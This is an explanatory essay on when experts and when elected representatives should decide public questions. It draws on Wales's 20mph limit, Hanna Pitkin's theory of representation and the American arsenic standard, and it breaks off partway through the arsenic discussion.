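# Expertise and judgement in public decisions: when experts should decide and when elected representatives should

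## Expert panels, elected representatives and the questions they decide

Governments settle public questions through elected representatives and experts. Voters elect representatives to a parliament, a council or a presidency, and can vote them out. Experts hold their posts because they know a subject: economists on a central bank's rate-setting committee, scientists who assess medicines, engineers who write building codes. People have long disputed which group should have the last word, and on what. Plato wanted the wise to rule. In 1967 the political theorist Hanna Pitkin argued that the work of elected representatives lies between questions an expert can answer and matters of mere taste. Economists and political scientists have since modelled the choice between the two groups and compared how elected and appointed officials behave in office.

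### One decision and the questions inside it

On 17 September 2023 the default speed limit on most lit streets in Wales fell from 30 miles per hour to 20. Welsh ministers had proposed the order in June 2022, and the Senedd, the Welsh parliament, approved it the next month by 39 votes to 15, according to *Critique of the anti 20mph Senedd petition*, a page from 20's Plenty for Us, which campaigns for such limits. Ministers had an assessment of costs and benefits, which takes up most of the Welsh Government's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Restricted Roads (20 mph Speed Limit) (Wales) Order* (2022). Deciding whether to lower the limit involved at least four questions.

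Officials had to forecast what would happen under each limit. They began with 28 deaths a year, the average on Welsh 30mph roads from 2015 to 2019, and applied a formula from crash research:

deaths at the new speed = deaths at the old speed × (new speed ÷ old speed)^α

Free-flowing British traffic averages about 31mph under a 30mph limit and 26mph under a 20mph limit. In the research, the exponent α relating speed to deaths is 2.6, so this drop in speed should reduce deaths by a little over a third. After adjusting for future traffic, the officials forecast 9 fewer deaths, 98 fewer serious injuries and 219 fewer slight injuries a year. They weighed these reductions against a delay of slightly under a minute on the average trip.

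Nobody could be very sure how many deaths the policy would prevent. The 95% confidence interval for α runs from 0.3 to 4.9. The lower value implies a 5% fall in deaths and the upper value a 58% fall, so the official estimate ranged from 1 to 15 deaths avoided a year. Most of the earlier evidence came from small urban zones, and nobody in the UK had tried the policy on this scale.

The officials valued each outcome using the standard British transport values, which in 2010 prices put about £1.65 million on preventing a death and just under £10 on an hour of a commuter's time. On those values, the lost time comes to £6.4 billion over thirty years. The safety gains come to £1.4 billion and the extra cycling and walking to £0.5 billion, so the policy makes a net loss of about £4.5 billion. Without the lost time, it would make a net gain of £1.9 billion. The value placed on lost time is so large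 relative to the benefits that the policy scores better the less drivers obey it. If speeds fell by only half as much as forecast, the estimated loss would shrink to £2 billion.

The last question is who should bear the losses. Commuters and leisure travellers lose time worth £4.7 billion and businesses lose time worth £1.6 billion, but most of them each lose too little to notice. Far fewer people are injured, and the injury rates for child pedestrians are much higher in deprived neighbourhoods. Paul Rock, a Green member of the Senedd, raised this question when he asked colleagues "whose freedom do we value in society?" in a 2026 debate covered in Bro Radio's *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*.

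Julie James, the minister responsible, said she was "satisfied that the benefits justify the likely costs". She could not have reached that conclusion from the figures alone, because her officials reckoned that the other benefits, even if tripled, would not outweigh the central estimate of lost time. They had presented the time cost separately for this reason, and left ministers to decide how much weight to give it.

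### Kinds of question

A *factual question* is one whose answer depends on how the world is, regardless of what anyone wants. Whether the last bus has gone is a factual question, and so is how many deaths a lower limit would prevent, though the second is far harder to answer. A *value question* asks what is worth having or what people owe to one another, such as whether a daughter who nursed a parent should inherit more than a son who did not. In a *trade-off*, getting more of one valued thing means getting less of another, as when a family rents a larger flat but spends more time travelling to work.

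*Taste* differs from all of these, because someone who prefers tea to coffee owes nobody a reason and cannot be mistaken. *Judgement* means deciding what to do when the facts are relevant but do not settle the choice. Suppose a family must decide whether a grandfather with failing eyesight should keep driving. An optician can measure his sight and an insurer can estimate his chance of a crash. The family must still decide how much his independence is worth and how much risk he may impose on strangers, but it would decide badly if it ignored both findings.

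People often mistake disagreements about values for disagreements about facts, and vice versa. In September 2026 the party Reform called for Wales to scrap its 20mph limit, citing 1,361 people killed or seriously injured on Welsh roads in 2025. Peters (2026), in *Reform wants Wales's 20mph limit scrapped*, reported that the Senedd's researchers had found casualties falling on 20mph roads. Both can be true, because Reform's figure covers all Welsh roads, including motorways. The government prefers to combine 20mph and 30mph roads in its comparison, because most 30mph roads became 20mph roads. Browning (2026), in *Welsh road casualties fall 35% on 20mph and 30mph roads*, reported that casualties on these roads fell 35%, from 584 in the second quarter of 2023 to 378 in the same quarter of 2026.

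Whether the limit caused the fall is also a factual question, but a before-and-after comparison alone cannot answer it. *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, a Welsh Government press release of October 2026, reports a 20% drop in casualties over the latest year both on 20mph and 30mph roads and on all Welsh roads, so something besides the new limit probably contributed that year. Better statistics could in principle settle this, but not Rock's question, because two members who agreed about every number could still vote on opposite sides of it.

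What the public wants is also a factual question, and a difficult one. In a representative survey of 1,000 people in November 2020, 81% supported a 20mph limit. In the 2021 consultation, which was open to anyone, 53% of about 6,000 respondents opposed it. The government attributed the difference to sampling, since people choose whether to answer a consultation. How far ministers should follow either result is a value question.

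### Advising, deciding and carrying out

*Technocratic decision-making* means that people chosen for their specialist knowledge, whom voters cannot remove, make the decision themselves. *Representative decision-making* means that people elected to act for others make the decision and answer for it at elections. In *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy*, the political scientist Gilley (2016) adds that each has its own test of a good decision. The democratic test is whether all citizens, on equal terms, or their elected representatives took part. The technocratic test is whether the policy is feasible, is based on evidence and has benefits greater than its costs. The Welsh limit passed the democratic test but failed the technocratic one when time was priced in the standard way.

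An *expert panel* is a group chosen for its knowledge of a subject. It may advise or decide, and you can rarely tell which from its name. In Wales a taskforce advised but ministers and the Senedd decided, so this was representative decision-making, however much the taskforce shaped the policy. Local councils then carried out the decision by changing the signs and choosing which roads would stay at 30mph.

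The roles can overlap. Senedd Research, the parliament's research service, describes the taskforce as set up to consider *whether* 20mph should become the default. According to the government's memorandum, the First Minister announced the policy in May 2019 and the taskforce assembled afterwards, which suggests its job was closer to working out *how* to do this. Councils also had real discretion. The council on Ynys Môn (Anglesey) later considered 25 proposals to restore a 30mph limit and approved 22.

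Confusion between advising and deciding did more harm during the Covid-19 pandemic, when British ministers said repeatedly that they were "following the science". Their main scientific advice came from SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies. A submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) stated that the role of SAGE and of the government's chief scientific adviser was "to provide advice, not to make decisions", and that balancing the competing considerations was a job for elected politicians. The Inquiry took a similar view in its November 2025 report, extracted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025). It found that the phrase misled the public into thinking that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice, and that this may have contributed to the threats and abuse some experts received. The confusion also makes ministers less accountable, because they have less of a decision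 to defend when they seem only to be passing on a scientific finding.

### How each gets the job, answers for it and loses it

Elected representatives get their power from a vote and can lose it in the next one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* calls these authorisation and accountability. It reports that the political theorist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes two meanings of accountability, which are giving an account of what one did and why, and facing a sanction. Accountability in the full sense requires a person to explain a decision to someone who can impose a consequence for it.

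A petition to the Senedd against Wales's 20mph speed limit drew 469,571 signatures, more than any before it, and members debated it in May 2024. Two years later Labour, which had introduced the limit, lost the Welsh election. In the column *20mph and all that*, Davies (2026), a Labour politician who still defends the policy, concedes that commentators routinely give it as one of the reasons for the defeat. The newly elected Senedd nevertheless voted 51 to 37 that autumn against scrapping the limit. Voters can remove a government, but they judge everything it did at once, so it is hard to infer their view of one policy from the result.

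Experts who decide are usually appointed, often by elected politicians and often for a fixed term. They answer for their decisions by publishing reasons, appearing before legislators, and going to court if someone challenges them. They also care about their reputation among other experts. Voters cannot dismiss them, so it matters a great deal who can, and on what grounds.

Until 29 June 2026, American law allowed a president to remove commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". President Trump dismissed one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, in March 2025 on none of those grounds. *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (NPR, 2026) reports that the only reason she received was that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.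 On 29 June, the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by six votes to three. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on the same day the court left Lisa Cook in her post as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her case continues. Governors serve terms of up to fourteen years, and a president may remove them only "for cause".

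Both women were appointed to make decisions, but a commissioner must now keep an elected president content, while a governor need not. How technocratic decision-making is depends heavily on the rules for dismissing the officials who decide.

Experts who only advise have a less fixed role. A minister can appoint them, ignore their advice or stop asking for it. They do not answer for the final decision because they do not make it, which is one reason to keep clear who does.

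### A simple rule and three doubts about it

Many people would divide the work by the rule *facts to experts, values to representatives*. Experts work out what each option would do, and elected people choose among the results. Gilley describes a similar rule in political theory, "democracy for ends and technocracy for means", and traces it to writers such as Michael Walzer, who held that a navigator's skill does not help decide where the passengers want to go. Winston Churchill's version was that experts should be "on tap but not on top". The rule lets experts decide some things outright, provided that elected people have set the aim. Many parliaments, for example, give a central bank an inflation target and leave it to choose the interest rate.

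The Welsh assessment follows the rule almost exactly, since officials made the forecasts and left the weighing to ministers. It also gives reason to doubt that the rule can work.

*Facts and values may be inseparable.* About three quarters of the estimated time cost comes from trips delayed by less than two minutes. British practice is to value every minute at the same rate, but some studies have found that people put little or no value on savings of under five minutes. The choice between these approaches looks technical, and it could turn a large loss into a gain. Gilley raises the same difficulty about means and ends. He argues that if Singaporeans had voted against casinos and then asked experts to design resorts without them, the experts would immediately have faced new questions about what the resorts were for. The problem is more acute in a long American dispute over how much arsenic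 to allow in drinking water.

*Experts may not know.* A minister given a forecast of between 1 and 15 deaths avoided each year still has to do a lot of guessing. During the pandemic, advisers were sometimes mistaken. BBC News reported that Sir Patrick Vallance, who was chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, told the Covid inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could use restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infection. If experts do little better than informed outsiders on some kinds of question, the case for letting them decide those questions is weaker, even when the questions are purely factual.

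*Incentives may matter more than knowledge.* The rule assumes that each side will use what it knows for the public's benefit. A minister who believes that a speed limit saves lives but sees 469,571 signatures against it has a reason to drop it that is unrelated to the evidence. An official whom nobody can dismiss doesn't face that pressure, but can also neglect what the public wants or serve the opinion of fellow specialists. On this view, the question to ask about any decision-maker is what happens to them if they get a decision wrong.

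## Pitkin's argument that representation suits questions of judgement

To leave value questions to representatives, we need some idea of what a representative does. Pitkin (1967), in *The Concept of Representation*, looked for that idea in how people use the word "representation". Political scientists who measure how well a parliament represents its voters have to know what counts as representing, and two who disagree about that will measure different things. Pitkin therefore held that questions about what representation is "are not fully separable from the question of what 'representation' means".

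People use the word "representation" very widely. A map represents a city, an attorney represents a client and an actor represents Macbeth. In each case something absent is in some sense present. Pitkin thought this shared meaning was paradoxical and far too vague to tell a member of parliament what to do. She therefore examined the main uses separately, asking what each gets right and what it leaves out. *Hanna Fenichel Pitkin and the Dilemmas of Political Thinking* (Mathiowetz, 2016) connects this method with a suspicion throughout Pitkin's work that theorists often try to get rid of a real political tension by defining a term. Pitkin preferred to leave the tension in view.

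### Authority, likeness and symbols

Pitkin objects to two formal views of representation. The first, which she finds in Thomas Hobbes, defines a representative as anyone with the authority to make decisions that bind other people. The second defines a representative as anyone who must eventually answer to those people, usually at an election. Hardoš's doctoral thesis on experts in democracies, *Expert Review* (2014), explains her objection that both views describe how representing begins or ends but leave out the activity itself. A member of parliament who ignored her constituents for four years and then stood for re-election on the proper date would satisfy both definitions.

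*Descriptive representation* means standing for a group by resembling it, as a sample or a portrait does. On this view, a legislature should look like the country. Pitkin asks which features should match and how closely, since a stick figure can represent a man as much as a Rembrandt portrait can. Hardly anyone would want parliament to match the country's share of incompetent people. Resemblance can provide information about a group, but it doesn't involve acting for the group, any more than a map acts for the city it shows. The same doubt applies to panels of citizens chosen by lot.

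A flag or a king represents a country in another way, as a *symbol*. The connection exists only because people believe in it, so on this view a political representative's job would be to make people believe. Pitkin pointed out that a dictator who could get a crowd of people to want what he wanted would then represent them, and fascist writers did argue this.

Pitkin did not reject any of these views. Elections, some likeness between members and voters, and voters' belief that someone speaks for them help a system of representation to work. But none of these explains what a representative should do from day to day.

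### Acting for other people

Pitkin defines representing as "acting in the interest of the represented, in a manner responsive to them". The definition has two parts, and a person can satisfy either without the other. A guardian who manages a small child's savings acts in the child's interest but does not respond to the child's views on investment. A messenger who reads out a letter responds fully to the sender but does not act.

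The people represented must therefore be able to judge for themselves. Hardoš quotes Pitkin's remark that taking care of someone "helpless or totally incompetent is not representing". The representative must also have some freedom, since otherwise the represented would just be acting through a tool. Because both sides can think for themselves, they will sometimes disagree, but Pitkin says that conflict between them "must be possible and yet nevertheless not occur", at least not seriously and persistently. Constituents need not have an opinion on every clause of every bill, but they must be able to object, and a representative who goes against their wishes needs a good reason.

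Few members could meet this standard on every vote, and Pitkin didn't expect them to. She applied it mainly to whole systems. A government represents people when its institutions stand ready to respond to them over the long run, even if a particular minister sometimes doesn't. For the same reason, she treated members as people from different places who work out a national interest by dealing with one another, not as agents of one district or as national leaders with no local ties.

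Pitkin's argument is weakest in its account of constituents' interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that she never adequately explains how to identify what is objectively in their interest. Sometimes she implies that constituents should have a say in it. In the end she asks observers to judge representatives by the reasons they give for departing from constituents' preferences. This test is usable because anyone can read a minister's reasons and decide whether they are any good. But readers still need a view of the constituents' interest to tell a good reason from a plausible excuse.

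### Delegates and trustees

Writers on representation have argued for centuries over what members should do when they disagree with the people who elected them. A *delegate* does what constituents ask. A *trustee* does what he or she thinks best for them. Pitkin calls these the mandate and independence views, and describes a range of positions running from one to the other:

- The representative acts only on explicit instructions.
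- The representative has some discretion, but must consult constituents before doing anything new or controversial, and then obey them or resign.
- The representative does what constituents would probably want until they send instructions.
- The representative does what seems best, except where campaign promises rule it out.
- The representative is completely free, and constituents have no right even to demand promises.

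Defenders of the mandate view argue that constituents send a representative to do something they could have chosen and understood themselves, so the purpose remains theirs. They also ask why a locality should elect a representative who is not meant to act for it. They add that if constituents in every district get what they want, the nation does too, because the nation is the sum of its districts.

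The usual defender of the trustee view is Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century writer and politician. In 1774 he told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to the British Parliament, that a member owed them his judgement and would betray them if he gave it up to their opinion. Pitkin shows that this advice rested on an unusual theory of interests. Burke thought there were only a few interests, such as the mercantile, the agricultural and the professional, and that each locality shared in just one. In his theory they were also "unattached", meaning that the agricultural interest, for example, existed apart from what any farmer wanted.

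This explains how Burke could say that Birmingham was represented in Parliament although it elected no members. Bristol did elect members, and both places lived by trade, so whoever looked after Bristol's trading interest also looked after Birmingham's. The same idea explains why Burke saw little value in voters instructing their representatives. If an interest is objective, intelligent people can find it through study and debate, and Burke believed that every well-ordered society had a "natural aristocracy" fit to do so. He thought most other people incapable of governing themselves.

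The theory fails if people in one trade want different things. A farmer who sells grain gains from a high price, while a farmer who buys it to feed pigs loses. No amount of study would reveal one shared agricultural interest in the price of grain, so someone would have to choose between the two farmers or strike a bargain.

### Standing in for Jones

Pitkin reduces the dispute to one representative acting for one person. Suppose Jones sends you to a business conference in his place because the subject is finance and he is bad with figures. When you have to make a decision, you might ask what Jones would do. He would be horrified by the figures and probably decide wrongly. Acting for another person, Pitkin writes, "is not acting on the stage", and nobody thinks you should imitate Jones in this.

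The only guides left are what Jones would want and what would be best for him. Usually they agree, but the best offer at the conference might come from a firm Jones despises. Signing may make him money but be something he would never have done, while refusing may indulge a grudge he would drop if he saw the figures. What you should do depends on how strongly he feels, how much money is involved and whether you can phone him. If you always followed his wishes, there would be no point in sending someone who understands finance, but if you always put his welfare first, it would be odd to say that you were there for Jones.

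Pitkin thinks neither side can win, roughly because each treats half of what representing means as the whole. As Hardoš puts Pitkin's point, if voters needed only delegates, they could send their wishes in an envelope. But representatives who habitually do what their constituents think foolish or wrong no longer represent them and simply rule. The meaning of "representing" excludes both extremes but leaves a wide range of positions between them, and it doesn't determine how a member should vote on a particular issue.

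Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, argued in a 2009 article that the labels *trustee* and *delegate* run together three separate distinctions. Representatives may aim at the good of the whole country or only of their own voters, rely on their own judgement or their voters', and care a great deal or hardly at all about losing office. These combine into eight types, several of which fit neither label. For example, a member who decides for herself what would most help her district is like a trustee in relying on her own judgement, but like a delegate in serving only her own voters.

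Pitkin had noticed some of this, since she complained that the dispute had become mixed up with the conflict between local and national interests and with the role of parties. Her argument about Jones survives Rehfeld's criticism fairly well because it concerns only whose judgement should prevail. Awkwardly, though, both a Burkean trustee and an ideal central banker aim at the good of the whole, rely on their own judgement and take little notice of threats to remove them. Rehfeld's three distinctions therefore don't separate the trustee from the expert, and whatever does must lie elsewhere.

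### Where questions of judgement fit

If the meaning of "representation" leaves the matter open, something else must explain why Burke took one side and others took the opposite one. Pitkin argues that a writer's position follows from his or her whole picture of political life, which she calls *metapolitics*. This picture includes a view of how capable rulers and ruled are, and a view of what political questions are like. The dispute over experts also concerns what political questions are like.

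The more a writer thinks that political questions have correct answers, the more sense it makes to choose knowledgeable people and let them get on with it. Burke went a long way in this direction. Pitkin says that on his view the counting of votes in Parliament hardly matters, so long as "all facts and arguments be accurately and wisely set forth". The more a writer thinks that political choices are matters of taste, the less excuse a representative has for preferring his own taste to that of his constituents. Pitkin believed that both pictures were wrong, and her reasons make up an argument about which questions suit representatives:

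1. If a question has a correct answer that specialists can find, an expert who finds it is solving a problem. The expert represents nobody by doing so.
2. If a question is purely one of arbitrary taste, reasons have no bearing on it. Nobody has an interest in the outcome that a representative could pursue by thinking harder.
3. Representing, in the sense of acting for others, requires an interest to pursue and people with views of their own to respond to.
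4. Political questions mix facts with value commitments, so reasons bear on them without always producing agreement.
5. Political questions therefore lie between the expert's problems and matters of taste, and representation belongs there.

Pitkin, as quoted by Hardoš, wrote that the scientist working on a technical problem "is not representative at all, is not deciding anything". She thought representation was out of place where "no value commitments, no decisions, no judgment are involved". But political questions, she argued, involve "both facts and value commitments, both ends and means". She described political life as a combination of bargaining among people with conflicting commitments and common deliberation in which facts and arguments count.

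### A bridge, a flag and a pension

The premises are easier to assess on particular questions.

The first premise fits questions such as the load limit on a bridge. An engineer can inspect the steel, calculate the stresses and estimate the weight at which the bridge would fail. If she says 60 tonnes and the right figure is 50, she is wrong even if most local drivers prefer 60. It would make no sense for a council to decide the figure by vote.

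However, the sign at the end of the bridge will give a lower number than 60, perhaps 40, because someone has chosen a margin for rust, careless drivers and errors in the calculation. A wider margin makes a collapse less likely but sends more lorries the long way round, so choosing one means trading safety against convenience. Usually a building code sets the margin and nobody notices the choice. The first premise therefore holds for the breaking point but not clearly for the posted limit, though most people would call both engineering. How often experts' work contains such choices is a separate and large question.

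The colour of a flag seems to be the opposite case. If a new town has to pick between two shades of green, no expert can discover the right one, and a representative who studied the matter for a month would be no better able to choose. The town could hold a vote or toss a coin. This supports the second premise, with one qualification. A councillor could find out which green her neighbours liked and vote for it, and in everyday speech she would be representing them. Pitkin would have to say that she was only carrying a message, which fits Pitkin's definition of representation, but that definition is narrower than ordinary usage.

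The choice of a real flag is seldom arbitrary. When New Zealanders voted in 2016 to keep their flag, supporters of a change objected to the British emblem in its corner, and many opponents thought of the soldiers who had served under it. People gave reasons, and some of them changed their minds. A minority that sees a flag as the badge of those who once ruled it also has a lot at stake in the design. The second premise does not apply in such cases. Where a question falls on Pitkin's scale therefore depends on what people have at stake in it, and not only on its subject matter.

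The pension age fits her argument best. A government thinking of raising it from 66 to 68 can ask actuaries to forecast how long people will live and how much the change would save. These are factual questions, and a minister should not guess at the answers. But roofers tend to wear out sooner than accountants and die younger, so they would lose a larger share of their retirement. Younger workers would pay lower taxes now and retire later. Deciding what each group owes the others is a value question, and two ministers with the same forecast could reasonably disagree about it.

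Both halves of the third premise also apply. Constituents have an interest in a pension scheme that does not run out of money, but those aged 64 probably wish to retire soon. A member who votes for the rise may be acting in their interest but against their wishes, and owes them an explanation.

A parliament can try to turn the setting of a pension age into a question for experts. Denmark, for instance, ties its pension age to life expectancy, so statisticians can measure how long people live and work out the new age. Politicians still have to make a value judgement about whether people who gain a year of life should spend all of it at work or only part, but they can do this once, in advance, and leave the rest to arithmetic. Pitkin's scale suggests that this is a sensible division, and that elected representatives should be able to reopen the formula if, say, only the well-off start living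 longer.

### A test for decisions or an account of a word

Pitkin's conclusion concerns where the idea of representation applies. It does not establish that the scale is a rule for giving technical questions to experts and political ones to elected people. Even if an expert represents nobody, the expert may still be the right person to decide. For example, a judge who rules on whether a punishment is cruel has to weigh values. Few people would call the judge their representative, yet many of them want a judge to make that ruling.

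Deriving a rule about who should decide from the meaning of "representation" requires a further premise, such as that people who must live under a value choice are entitled to have it made by someone who acts for them and answers to them. Many democrats would accept that premise, but it is a claim about fairness, which no study of English usage could prove. Pitkin noted that in German the word for representation in art has no conceptual link with the word for representation in court or in government, but this difference in vocabulary does not mean that German voters need a different constitution. She later admitted that her book had taken the connection between representation and democracy for granted.

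The line between the two readings isn't perfectly sharp. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some theorists treat representation as a normative idea, so that saying what it is already involves saying something about what it should be. Pitkin seems to be one of them. On her account, calling a government representative means crediting it with serving people's interests and responding to their objections, which a government can fail to do. Her definition therefore provides a standard for judging representatives, but not a procedure for deciding who should make which decisions.

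If it were used as a procedure, someone would also have to decide which questions are technical, and whoever classifies a choice as technical can take it away from elected people. The Welsh speed-limit assessment included the value of a commuter's lost minute among its standard inputs, although that value was large enough to turn a gain into a loss. An official who treated it as a technical matter would have settled most of the policy before any minister saw it.

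Pitkin's argument does show that when an elected body hands experts a question that involves values, the people affected no longer have anyone who decides on their behalf and must respond to them. That loss may be worth accepting if the experts decide much better or if politicians have bad incentives, but the meaning of the word "representation" can't show whether either is true.

### Whether an expert can be a representative

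The exclusion of experts has drawn the most criticism, and it does seem strange at first, because people hire lawyers, plumbers and doctors to do things for them. Pitkin discusses the idea that "whenever we seek professional help or services, we are asking to be represented". If that were right, a voter choosing a politician would be much like a patient choosing a surgeon, and no more entitled to give instructions.

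In reply, Pitkin distinguishes representatives from experts by whose action it is. When a representative signs a treaty, the country has signed it, but when a doctor cures a patient, nobody says that "the patient cured himself by the agency of Dr. Smith". The comparison with a surgeon also conflicts with her third premise, because it treats voters as people who can recognise a good result but could never have contributed to it. Her argument works well for doctors but less well for lawyers, who do act in a client's name. It shows that using specialist knowledge and representing someone are different activities, but it doesn't show that one person cannot do both. You were able to represent Jones, for example, partly because you understood finance.

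Michael Saward, a political theorist, rejects Pitkin's starting point. He regards representation as something people repeatedly claim before an audience that may accept or reject the claim. Elected politicians, campaigners and celebrities all make such claims, and some people base theirs on expertise. Hardoš explains that, on this view, a medical association might claim to represent the public's interest in competent doctors, and a central bank might claim to represent consumers' interest in a stable economy. Saward thinks some claims fail, and he expects rivals to contest claims and the wider democratic system to keep them in check.

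This describes a lot of politics well, including cases that Pitkin's definition hardly covers, such as a climate scientist who says that she speaks for future generations. Hardoš objects that the description doesn't distinguish successful representation from salesmanship. If representing means winning an audience's acceptance, a clever advertising campaign can do it. The political scientist Eline Severs similarly argues that people may *feel* represented while nobody acts on their interests. The new label doesn't solve any practical problem either. Calling central bankers representatives will not reassure someone who worries that they do not answer to voters. Saward's idea and Pitkin's are probably compatible, since his explains how people come to be seen as representatives and hers provides a test of whether they deserve to be.

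Mark Brown, who builds on Pitkin's work, suggests more modestly that experts contribute to representation without being full representatives. In *Citizen Panels and the Concept of Representation*, Brown (2006) divides democratic representation into authorisation, accountability, expertise, participation and resemblance. No institution needs all five if the system as a whole supplies them. An elected chamber may be strong on authorisation but weak on expertise, and an expert panel that advises it can supply some of the expertise it lacks. This fits Pitkin's view that representation is a feature of systems, and it gives experts a place in the system, which she seems to deny them in her remark about the scientist.

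Brown has also studied what happens when officials try to keep the two roles apart. An American law of 1972 requires federal advisory committees to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. In 2006 there were 916 of these committees, with more than 67,000 members. In *Fairly Balanced*, Brown (2008) found that officials assess members classified as experts by their professional competence, and those classified as representatives by their political interests. He considers this a double standard. Experts from different disciplines often assess the same problem differently, with conflicting political implications, so choosing the disciplines is partly a political act even when every member is competent. For example, an epidemiologist and an economist asked about closing schools will start with different questions. Brown thinks officials should balance such professional perspectives openly.

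Brown's case for doing so is strong, but it does not overturn Pitkin's conclusion. An expert who brings a perspective to a discussion represents it roughly as a sample represents a population, which gives the expert no authority to act for anyone. Brown accepts this, and in later work that Hardoš discusses, he holds that experts as such should keep to an advisory role. His argument therefore supports expert panels that advise, but not panels that decide.

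Future generations pose a harder problem, because they cannot choose a representative or object to one. Brown observes that people who claim to represent them often rely on professional credentials for their authority. Under Pitkin's definition, nobody can represent people who do not yet exist, because they have no wishes to respond to. Others can only look after them, as a guardian does. That may be right, but it means that a great many of the people affected by decisions about pensions, nuclear waste or the climate cannot be represented, and elected members have no obvious advantage over experts in looking after them.

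Hardoš gives the fullest defence of Pitkin's exclusion, but he begins by giving up part of her case. He calls her picture of the neutral expert dated. Health specialists and economists often face problems that involve value commitments, which puts their work in the middle range where she located politics, so her first premise covers far fewer experts than she supposed.

He reaches her conclusion by a different argument. Voters authorise representatives, while experts earn their standing from training, a record of results and recognition by other experts, which most voters are in no position to judge. Representatives should also respond to what the public wants, whereas an expert who did so would be worse at the job. A toxicologist who adjusted her findings to suit public opinion, for example, would no longer be worth consulting. On this account, Burke's trustee differs from the central banker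 in that voters elected the trustee and could vote him out. Burke himself gave up his Bristol seat in 1780 because he expected to lose it.

Hardoš's argument is more convincing for experts who report findings than for experts who decide. A toxicologist should ignore public opinion about whether a chemical causes cancer, but it is much less clear that she should do so when choosing how many cancers are acceptable. In making that choice she exercises judgement over other people's interests, and no one has authorised her as voters authorise a member of parliament. Hardoš compares experts' role in politics to that of courts reviewing legislation, where unelected judges hold elected bodies to a standard that does not depend on votes. He thinks a democracy can accept this from experts too, if citizens have formal ways to contest expert bodies' decisions and examine the experts' credentials. Those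 safeguards would give citizens some of the power to object that Pitkin thought essential, although citizens would still have no vote on who decides.

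## Whether facts can be separated from values

Pitkin thought that political questions mix facts with value commitments. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a way to separate them. If it works, experts can supply the facts for a decision and elected representatives can supply the values.

### Probabilities from experts, values from representatives

The theory recommends choosing the option with the highest *expected value*:

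V(a) = p₁(a) × v₁ + p₂(a) × v₂ + … + pₙ(a) × vₙ

Here a is one of the options and V(a) is its expected value. The possible outcomes are numbered from 1 to n, and exactly one of them will happen. The probability of outcome 1 if the government chooses a is p₁(a), and v₁ is a number for how good outcome 1 would be. The other terms work the same way.

Suppose a council must decide tonight whether to grit its roads. A forecaster puts the chance of ice at 30%. Gritting costs £5,000 and makes the roads safe. Ice on untreated roads would cause crashes and broken wrists, which the councillors consider as bad as losing £20,000. The expected value of gritting is −£5,000, and the expected value of not gritting is 0.3 × −£20,000 = −£6,000, so the council should grit. Councillors who put the harm at £15,000 would get −£4,500 for not gritting and would decide not to grit.

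The algebra expresses the rule *facts to experts, values to representatives*, because the forecaster does not need to judge how bad a broken wrist is and the councillors do not need to understand meteorology. The rule works if experts can estimate the probabilities without relying on values, and if representatives can put a number on how good or bad each outcome is.

### The American limit on arsenic

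In January 2001 the Environmental Protection Agency, which regulates American drinking water, cut the legal limit for arsenic from 50 micrograms per litre to 10. The old limit dated from 1975, before scientists had classified arsenic as a carcinogen, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arsenic in Drinking Water*. Congress had told the agency to set limits as close as feasible to a harmless level, and the agency took that level to be zero for arsenic. Since 1996 Congress had also allowed the agency to set a looser limit where the benefits of the strictest feasible one would not justify the costs.

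The agency thought water companies could feasibly get down to 3 micrograms. The EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2001) compares four possible limits with the old one, using annual figures in 1999 dollars:

| Limit (micrograms per litre) | Deaths avoided | Benefits ($m) | Costs ($m) | Benefits minus costs ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 to 74 | 214 to 491 | 698 | −484 to −207 |
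| 5 | 29 to 54 | 191 to 356 | 415 | −224 to −59 |
| 10 | 21 to 30 | 140 to 198 | 180 | −41 to +17 |
| 20 | 10 to 11 | 66 to 75 | 67 | −1 to +9 |

To get the benefits, officials multiplied each death avoided by $6.1 million and each non-fatal cancer avoided by $607,000. For the limit of 10, the high estimate is 29.8 deaths and 25.9 non-fatal cancers:

(29.8 × $6.1m) + (25.9 × $0.607m) ≈ $198m

The $6.1 million is a *value of a statistical life*, not the price of any particular person. Economists estimate it by comparing wages in safer and more dangerous jobs to find how much extra pay workers get for a small extra risk. If 100,000 workers each accept $61 a year for an additional 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they accept $6.1 million for one expected death. Sunstein therefore writes in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* that the figure "comes from real-world markets". Nobody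 had a similar figure for surviving cancer, so the agency used one for avoiding chronic bronchitis.

Under the formula, a limit of 10 is best on the high estimates, but on the low estimates the costs of every new limit exceed its benefits, and the old limit of 50 is narrowly better than 20. The agency chose 10 partly because of benefits it could not count. Arsenic may also cause skin and prostate cancers, heart disease and nerve damage, but nobody knew how often it does so at low doses. The agency also relied on the wording of the law, which required it to maximise the reduction in health risks at a justifiable cost. On the high estimate, a limit of 20 would have avoided less than half as many deaths as a limit of 10.

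### Measured numbers and chosen numbers

In *The Arithmetic of Arsenic*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001) examined how the agency got its figures. He concluded that on reasonable assumptions the new limit could save anywhere from 0 to 112 lives a year, with benefits of between nothing and $560 million. Elsewhere in the same draft, he gives ranges of 5 to 112 lives and $10 million to $1.2 billion. He thought there was "no obviously right decision" with ranges like these.

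Some of the inputs were measurements. Surveys had recorded how much arsenic was in American water, and engineers knew roughly what treatment plants cost. Researchers had counted cancer deaths in Taiwanese villages where people drank far more arsenic than most Americans do. Economists had data on wages in dangerous jobs. All of these measurements contain errors that better data would reduce.

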